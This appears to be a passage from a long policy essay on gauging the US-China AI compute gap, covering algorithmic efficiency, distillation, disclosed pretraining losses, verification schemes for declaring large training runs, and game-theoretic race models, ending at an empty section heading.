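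Efficiency can easily be a larger source of error than the chip count. Suppose an observer's upper bound for a rival's chips is 1.7 times her best guess, as in ChinaTalk's estimate for China, and her upper bound for its efficiency is twice her best guess. Multiplying the two puts the upper bound for effective compute at 3.4 times her best guess, though about 2.4 times is more realistic if the errors are independent. A perfect chip count would lower that 2.4 only to 2.0.

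Several estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency grows quickly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree: Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, Amodei guessed that efficiency improves about four times a year, and a study of open models found about three times. At three times a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips could reproduce a fixed result after about 25 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* includes only models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach a capability level. It estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, which would shorten the wait to seven to ten months. That estimate depends partly on subjective weights and presumably includes some help from distillation, but it fits the short lag of Chinese models better than the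 lower figures do.

These rates assume a fixed target, but the leader's algorithms improve too. A rival with fewer chips must therefore be more efficient than the leader to catch up, and DeepSeek made that harder for itself by publishing its methods. China has about a seventh as much compute inside its borders as the United States, so its developers would have to be about seven times as efficient as American developers to match their effective compute.

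Efficiency also depends partly on the number of chips. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the efficiency gains of the past decade came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP but by 4 in a run of 10^25. A rival limited to small runs would gain little from such an innovation even if it knew every detail. This makes the chip count somewhat more informative than the simple product implies, though DeepSeek's runs were already large enough to benefit.

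### The dispute over distillation

Distillation gives a company some of the benefit of compute that another company paid for. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique when it released R1. The company trained six small models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The models became much better at mathematics without reinforcement learning of their own.

That month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek replied in the material published with its Nature paper that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. In November, Reuters reported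 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use for building competing models.

Reuters also reported that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies are less efficient than their models suggest, and they would fall behind if American companies blocked the copying. Satellites and chip records cannot settle the disagreement, and the best evidence is probably in the American companies' logs, where a large distillation effort should appear as an unusual pattern of questions.

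### More computation for each answer

R1 writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, so it uses more computation per question than V3 does. OpenAI's models show how much this kind of training and extra computation can add to capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, yet they score 127 and 149 on a capability index. He credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either model but scored 137, below o3's score.

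Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress from about the time such reasoning models appeared. Companies began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so it is hard to attribute the faster progress to either one alone. A fourth measure, based on a programming test, showed no acceleration. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which may have left the newer models little room to use their advantage.

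The same data center can provide many quick answers or fewer, better ones. A site that normally gives customers a million short answers an hour could instead give an army 10,000, using 100 times as much computation for each. An observer would see the same number of chips and might see the same power consumption.

### How OpenAI's progress went unseen for nine months

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses, which companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wanted developers to use loss as a basis for shared safety limits, and acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stood. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on text from OpenAI's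 own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

Two days later the evaluator METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in the data. It found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Extra compute normally lowers loss by less and less, so the change suggests that OpenAI had also become more efficient, although the loss figures alone cannot separate the effect of compute from that of efficiency.

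The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve may come from how the company measured it, and notes that the test data were limited. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break in their trends. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, which would affect the indexes but not the loss.

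The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute to run it on. This fits the timing well. It would mean that researchers had not suddenly begun to work seven times faster, but it would hardly reassure anyone trying to estimate a rival's strength, because the improvements had built up out of sight before they reached a model.

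*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how this could happen again under a limit on loss. Companies would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not yet use, and someone could later steal the algorithms or apply them very quickly. Even without a limit, OpenAI's acceleration began about nine months before outsiders saw the figures, which is as long as most estimates of the entire Chinese lag.

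Outside analysts have also underestimated a developer's efficiency by overestimating the compute it used. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, far less than outside analysts had assumed. A Chinese laboratory would be harder to judge than Anthropic, an American company that sells its models to the public.

### What a shortage of chips still prevents

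Compute still limits what a developer can do, and DeepSeek is a good example. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the company has repeatedly named access to compute as its greatest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model. In February 2025, at the height of R1's fame, DeepSeek had to stop customers from adding credit to their accounts because it was short of servers.

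Chinese developers' choice of chips suggests that they do not regard clever algorithms as a full substitute for good hardware. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware. They attribute this mainly to the small supply of Chinese chips and to Huawei's unreliable software. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to run finished models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

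Cunningham estimates how much the chip shortage slows training. He puts the pretraining of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming it was trained on as much text as another large Chinese model. A cluster of 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for a run of that size, and possibly as many as 146. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five. If the final run is a fifth of the total work, all of the work would take the Huawei cluster about eight months and the Nvidia cluster less than one. The company with Nvidia chips could try many more ideas in the same period, and its researchers would probably find more of the efficiency gains that make up for a shortage of chips.

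Serving customers also uses compute. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day using mostly the small version of V4, but only about 3 to 5 trillion using the large version. He estimates demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chat service. The chips can therefore meet demand if most customers use the small model, but perhaps not if they all want the large one. A country with few chips may have an excellent model and still be unable to use it throughout its economy or army.

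### Testing the models a rival releases

A test of a finished model measures the combined result of its chips, algorithms, distillation and extra computation, so the tester doesn't need to know how much each contributed. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing center, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest differences in software engineering and computer security. Eight months after the panic over cheap Chinese AI, CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

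CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and enforces the export controls, so its results need checking against others. They hold up fairly well. Its estimate that V4 Pro was about eight months behind is close to the average lag in Epoch AI's index. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found a large American lead, which would have been very hard to infer from a count of Moonshot's chips.

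Test results can go out of date quickly. At the end of July 2026, DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash, the smaller of its two models. Its design and size were the same as in April, and the only change was more training in the later stages. DeepSeek says the new version substantially outperforms the April preview of the larger V4 Pro on several programming and agent tests. Anyone still relying on the spring evaluations would have underrated DeepSeek by then, even though the company had not pretrained a new model.

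Testers also cannot evaluate a model that its owner keeps private. American companies have such models. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic, and according to Faisal, the lowest point on it belongs to a system that the company uses only internally. The effect on the measured lag depends on how long each side waits to release a finished model. If American companies wait one month and Chinese companies wait three, a lag of eight months between releases means a lag of six between finished models. If both wait equally long, the measured lag is correct, even though neither public model is its owner's best.

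Chinese companies that give their models away need publicity and users, so they have good commercial reasons to release them soon. A military laboratory would have no such reasons, so one could infer little about its models from weak results at Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The number of chips only loosely limits what such a laboratory can do. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, and Cunningham assumes that large Huawei clusters achieve 30% of their theoretical speed and make progress 40% to 75% of the time. On those assumptions, all 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger working together for 90 days would perform between 0.8 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below about that level. Epoch AI's count of the coolers is good evidence that Huawei has no rival to Colossus 2, but it does not rule out that the site has enough compute to train one very good model.

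## A proposed US-China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs

Satellites can help estimate how many chips a rival has, and tests can measure the models it releases, but neither shows what a data center is computing. Cold War satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile either. According to Wasil and colleagues, the later New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, in which the United States and Russia could confirm how many warheads each other's deployed missiles carried.

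*Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a comparable bargain for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation, and would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match.

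Neither country would have to limit its training runs. Each would only get warning of the other's large runs, which Daley calls a weaker bargain than a cap but still a useful one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that the same two countries lead a coalition to restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. That agreement would also rely on tracking chips, so much of the verification work would serve either one.

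Daley assumes that both governments want warning. This is plausible if they expect the competition to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. But if the country in the lead thinks it could gain a decisive and permanent advantage, it has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley also leaves out other countries for simplicity, although a real agreement would need the cooperation of countries like Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent chips.

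Daley gives no figure for the threshold, and it would be hard to choose one. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP each, so a threshold at that level would have exempted some of the best models of the year. Gains in algorithmic efficiency would put more models below a fixed threshold each year. He accepts that the threshold is a warning indicator that governments would have to keep revising.

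### What monitors could learn with consent

Working from outside, Epoch AI could say only that Horinger probably had between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could replace that range with a count, and Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each chip a unique identifier that inspectors can check against a declared inventory, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material.

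An inventory also shows which sites have enough chips for a large training run. An H100 running at 40% of its full speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP run of that length would take about 32,000 H100s. Monitors could watch a site with 5,000 much less closely.

At larger sites, monitors would need to know how the chips had been used. Suppose a site has 80,000 H100s, which provide about 173 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the owner's declared work explains 150 million, about 23 million are unexplained, enough for about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or a third of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Idle time or failed jobs might explain the gap, but monitors would have to add up such gaps over the year.

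*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes two checks that would work together. Monitors would re-run random pieces of the declared training on trusted computers and see whether the results roughly matched. If 5% of the declared pieces were false, and a re-run always exposed a false one, checking 50 pieces would catch at least one about 92% of the time. Sensors such as power meters would help show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, but that combining them with re-running and other restrictions reduced the amount that could go undetected to about 6% of a machine's declared capacity.

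No laboratory would hand its model and training code to a rival government for these checks, so Baker and colleagues propose running them on a small cluster of computers that both sides help to secure. The monitoring side would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The inspected side would control everything that left the cluster, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail", so that it could put its most valuable secrets in without the other side obtaining them.

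Some AI chips already have a similar feature, called Confidential Computing, which is meant to let an approved program work on encrypted data without showing the data to the people running the test. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but it was voluntary, and the participants were not trying to deceive the tester.

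### Which methods are ready

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods and estimate how much research each still needs. Baker and colleagues group theirs into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify a whole agreement on its own. The table sorts both sets by what each method requires.

| | Usable early | Needs more research or preparation | Needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
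| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, whistleblowers, customs records, financial intelligence | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers; energy monitoring | Chip location tracking; chips that report forbidden uses |
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programs, staff interviews, national intelligence | Sensors and simpler network taps fitted to existing equipment; re-running declared work | Taps on all traffic between chips; secure reporting features inside chips |

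Inspections are in the middle column because governments know how to conduct them but have not decided what standards to check. Simple inspections might not take long to prepare. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) catalogued verification mechanisms in 2024. According to 4o4-ai's summary of their work, inspectors could visit data centers to count chips, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras.

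Wasil and colleagues consider satellites a valuable starting point, while Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement that cannot do any part of the monitoring alone. Epoch AI's database covers only about a sixth of China's compute, which supports Baker and colleagues' view for medium-sized sites. Location tracking has advanced faster than Wasil and colleagues expected, since Nvidia now offers it in software for its newest chips.

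Baker and colleagues have the least confidence in security features built into today's chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification, and Intel counted 55 flaws found in comparable Intel and AMD technology in 2024. Some flaws are in the hardware and cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

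Separate devices avoid much of this difficulty, because designers can keep them simple and both governments can inspect them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one, a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic. Manufacturers would also have to produce millions of sensors if monitors wanted one on every chip.

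People could report violations without any new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. The chances would not really be independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect this method to weaken as AI takes over more of the research, and AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

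### Data centers that nobody declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: establishing that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared data centers did nothing else, and that no large data center went undeclared. A violator would exploit whichever task the monitors did worst. If monitors had a 95% chance of catching a violation in three of the tasks and a 30% chance in the fourth, their overall chance of catching a violator would be about 30%.

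The missing data center is probably the hardest of the four. Neither the Secure Gateway Device nor power meters would help, because monitors can install equipment only at sites they know about. Baker and colleagues therefore propose tracking chips instead of searching for buildings. Monitors would check random samples of chips at every stage from the factory to destruction, and enough missing chips would suggest an undeclared cluster, even if its location were unknown.

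For this they would also need access to chip factories, including those that make Huawei's chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Estimates of Soviet bomber production based on floor area were badly wrong, but inspectors inside a chip factory would know much more and would need only a maximum.

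Chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem. Estimates of the compute inside China range from about 1.7 million to 3.0 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled in. If Beijing declared 1.9 million, in line with its official figure, and the true number was 3.0 million, monitors would miss 1.1 million. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 34 times as many operations as the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Beijing might not know about all of them either, since their owners have had good reason to hide them. An amnesty for smuggled chips might improve the first inventory more than better sensors would.

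### Reassurance that gives away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation of why arms control is so rare, and Daley applies it to AI. A state will not limit itself unless it can check that its rival is complying. But the access it needs to check this may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a crisis or war. If access would reveal too much, the rival refuses it, and the two cannot reach an agreement even when both would prefer one.

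The difficulty of verification depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so a satellite can count them without anyone going inside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter a plant that may contain legitimate trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. Daley notes that disputes over biodefense and export controls also helped defeat attempts to create one, so the technology is only part of the explanation.

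Like missile silos, large AI clusters are visible from outside, but the same chips may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. To confirm that a training run stayed below the agreed threshold, monitors might ask how many chips a site had, how they were connected and how heavily the owner used them. They could then work out how quickly the country could mobilize its compute, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did military work.

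A register of chips would reveal much less than records of their use, which would include models and algorithms that a rival could copy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. If the two governments found Daley's whole agreement too intrusive, they might still accept a register, which would at least narrow the range of estimates for China's compute.

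### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

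Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would find at least one test 28% of the time, and seven would do so 55% of the time. Whether 55% is enough depends on how much harm five secret tests would do and how badly the other side wants to avoid being caught.

Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Gallagher treats the standard for "adequate" verification as a political choice, since technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable standards but can't determine which one to adopt. Opponents of the test ban correctly pointed out that a country might muffle an explosion underground, but how practical this was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. They chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any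 remaining risk as disqualifying. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the deception and the consequences of being caught.

An AI agreement would invite the same argument. Governments would have to decide what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Some objections would identify real defects. Others would come from people who opposed any agreement and could always think of another way to cheat, much as the Air Force in 1961 could always suspect another missile site.

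### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley's main argument is that improvements in AI monitoring may hurt rather than help, because the analysis that finds violations also finds secrets. By contrast, if improved seismometers had reduced the 50 suspicious tremors to 20, Khrushchev's three inspections would have found a test 60% of the time, slightly more often than seven would have among the original 50.

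A simple model shows when this would happen. Let k be the amount of detection the monitoring state gets from each unit of access, and m the amount of secret information each unit exposes. The monitoring state insists on detection of at least D, and the inspected state tolerates exposure of at most L. They can agree only if the access one needs is no more than the access the other will give:

D / k ≤ L / m

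Suppose D is 80, k is 20, L is 50 and m is 10. The monitoring state needs four units of access and the inspected state will allow five, so they can agree. Then better AI raises k to 32 and m to 25. Monitoring has improved, so the monitoring state now needs only 2.5 units, but the inspected state will allow only two, which makes agreement impossible.

Daley describes a loop that may follow. The inspected state restricts access because it fears espionage, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians and officials in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard, so D rises. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of espionage.

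The loop depends on whether AI improves spying more than detection. Daley offers no measurements, but he does give reasons for concern. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. The monitoring state can also keep the reports and analyze them years later with better AI. The 1972 agreements largely avoided this problem because American satellites would have photographed Soviet silos whether or not Moscow signed, but a government can keep its data center records private by refusing an agreement.

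His first remedy is "filterability", which means designing the system so that monitors learn whether the inspected state is complying and as little else as possible, while that state can check what they collected and kept. In the model, this lowers m. If m fell from 25 to 12.5, the inspected state would allow four units of access and the two sides could agree again. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could withstand a determined government.

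His second remedy is to test doubts before they become demands. Independent teams or, for sensitive work, a panel with security clearances would try out proposed ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance and publish how uncertain their results were. Politicians could still raise D, but they would have to explain why they wanted more than the evidence supported.

Daley also wants joint technical tests to begin before the two governments take firm positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so he proposes short testing cycles that could start with unofficial exercises.

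The system would also have to be fast, because a large cluster of new Nvidia chips could in theory do the main training of a leading model within days. If monitors discovered an illegal run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in stages.

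Even a well-monitored threshold covers only part of AI progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research into better algorithms, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Several would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and Scher says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

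By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not announced any plan to monitor training runs.

A US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 stalled, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had not issued a similar statement, and listed access and verification among the concerns that could complicate the talks. The first session took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

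Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements in which the two governments promised to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange on AI's risks and benefits in November. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), adds that the leaders agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. An incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but each government would still decide what to tell the other.

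Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

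The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced a more specific agreement between the leaders that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be harder to verify than a training threshold, because a strike that a person approved may look exactly like one that a machine ordered.

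Bessent also said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and he defended tighter limits on China's access to chips. These positions fit poorly with Daley's assumption that both governments would value warning more than secrecy. China may have its own reason to refuse, since an honest inventory would show Washington how well US export controls were working.

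American policy experts disagree about what the talks should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices for problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without arms-control bargaining. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to prepare for verification by building hardware for tests and a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without anyone's consent. The two approaches are compatible, and technical exchanges could eventually include the joint tests that Daley proposes. The leaders were next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

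## Race models and the argument that visibility speeds competition

Daley's proposal for monitoring training runs assumes that the United States and China would both be safer with more warning of each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) suggests the opposite. In its mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, disaster was least likely when no team knew any team's capability, including its own.

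### How the model works

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival's success. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

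Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the chance that its AI would work. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. So the laggard will try to overtake if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, which is the same as s being more than Δ/e. The leader can work this out too, and takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard:

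leader's safety = min(1, Δ / e)

With enmity at 1, a gap of 0.2 gives an 80% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.8 gives 20%. With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives 60%, and any gap above 0.5 reduces the chance to zero.

In a race between two teams, a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of c / (1 + e), capped at 1. A more capable team takes more precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team can win only by cutting them. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose μ / (2e), also capped at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and averages the results over all the capabilities they might have.

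| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster if neither knows anything | If each knows only its own capability | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but governments can't choose it. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to it, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Satellites and inspections affect the choice between the last two columns, where the result is less consistent. The paper's abstract says that more information means more danger, but with enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, learning about the rival lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge this exception in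 their discussion.

Public information makes the race more dangerous than private information does when capabilities vary widely (a high μ). If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the race is very dangerous only when both happen to be weak. If both capabilities are public, it is dangerous whenever they are close, which happens more often.

### What the observer finds

These averages cover every race that might occur, but a government is in only one of them. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1 and enmity is also 1. Before the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If they then learn that the laggard's capability is 0.2, the risk falls to 20%, but if they learn that it is 0.8, the risk rises to 80%. So even in the model usually cited against visibility, seeing a rival can slow the race if the rival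 is far behind.

The model also leaves out the kind of error that produced the missile gap. Its teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it came from, so nobody is systematically wrong. Suppose the leader believed the laggard's capability was 0.9 when it was 0.2. Under the public-information rule, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90% risk of disaster. Photographs that corrected the mistake would lower the risk to 20%.

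In the model, "public" means that both teams know the exact size of the gap. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Observation in 2026 reduces how much each side has to guess, so the real situation is somewhere between the model's private and public cases.

### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that allows for luck:

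probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 98% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the states' choices approach those in the older model.

Luck matters because it changes what a state gains by cutting corners. If a small lead hardly affects who wins, it isn't worth giving up safety for, and both states know this. Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risks for an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44. Letting the states know each other's capabilities made the race more dangerous only when m was above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Below that, it made the race safer.

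The danger of visibility therefore depends partly on how much a small lead in AI is worth. If a lead of several months means little militarily, as some analysts think, m is low and the two countries should want to see each other clearly. But if AI starts building its own successors, so that a lead of weeks grows into a permanent one, revealing that the race is close is much more dangerous.

Both models assume that taking precautions slows a competitor down. A company whose safety work also made its models more reliable, and so more useful, would have less reason to skimp on it. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors tried a version in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and states took fewer precautions because part of the benefit of each state's caution went to its rival. This version seems closer to AI, where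 companies in second and third place also train and release powerful models.

A large visible gap is reassuring in these models because the laggard has little hope of catching up. That can change if the race goes on for several rounds. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and his co-authors, related work by Stafford found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A very hostile rival may take more risks if it can see that it is losing.

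*The IAEA Solution* models a bargain that could prevent this, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only for some gaps between the two sides, so both would need to know roughly how far apart they were.

### The historical cases behind the models

Sputnik is probably the best historical case for visibility speeding up a race. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that Eisenhower gave the American satellite program low priority while he underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he sped the program up, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals.

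They also use the missile race as an example of what happens when capabilities are private. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and they suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this. But most of the American build-up came after the United States had learned it was wrong. By their count, it had 40 missiles in 1961 and over 1,000 by 1965. In their model, learning that it was so far ahead should have calmed the leader. The case is also an awkward test of the model because buying more missiles is not the same as skimping on safety.

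The atomic bomb is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty fell, the United States spent more and took more risks. The timing fits their explanation, but the country also entered the war in December 1941, which would have had much the same effect.

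### Did Stargate change China's plans?

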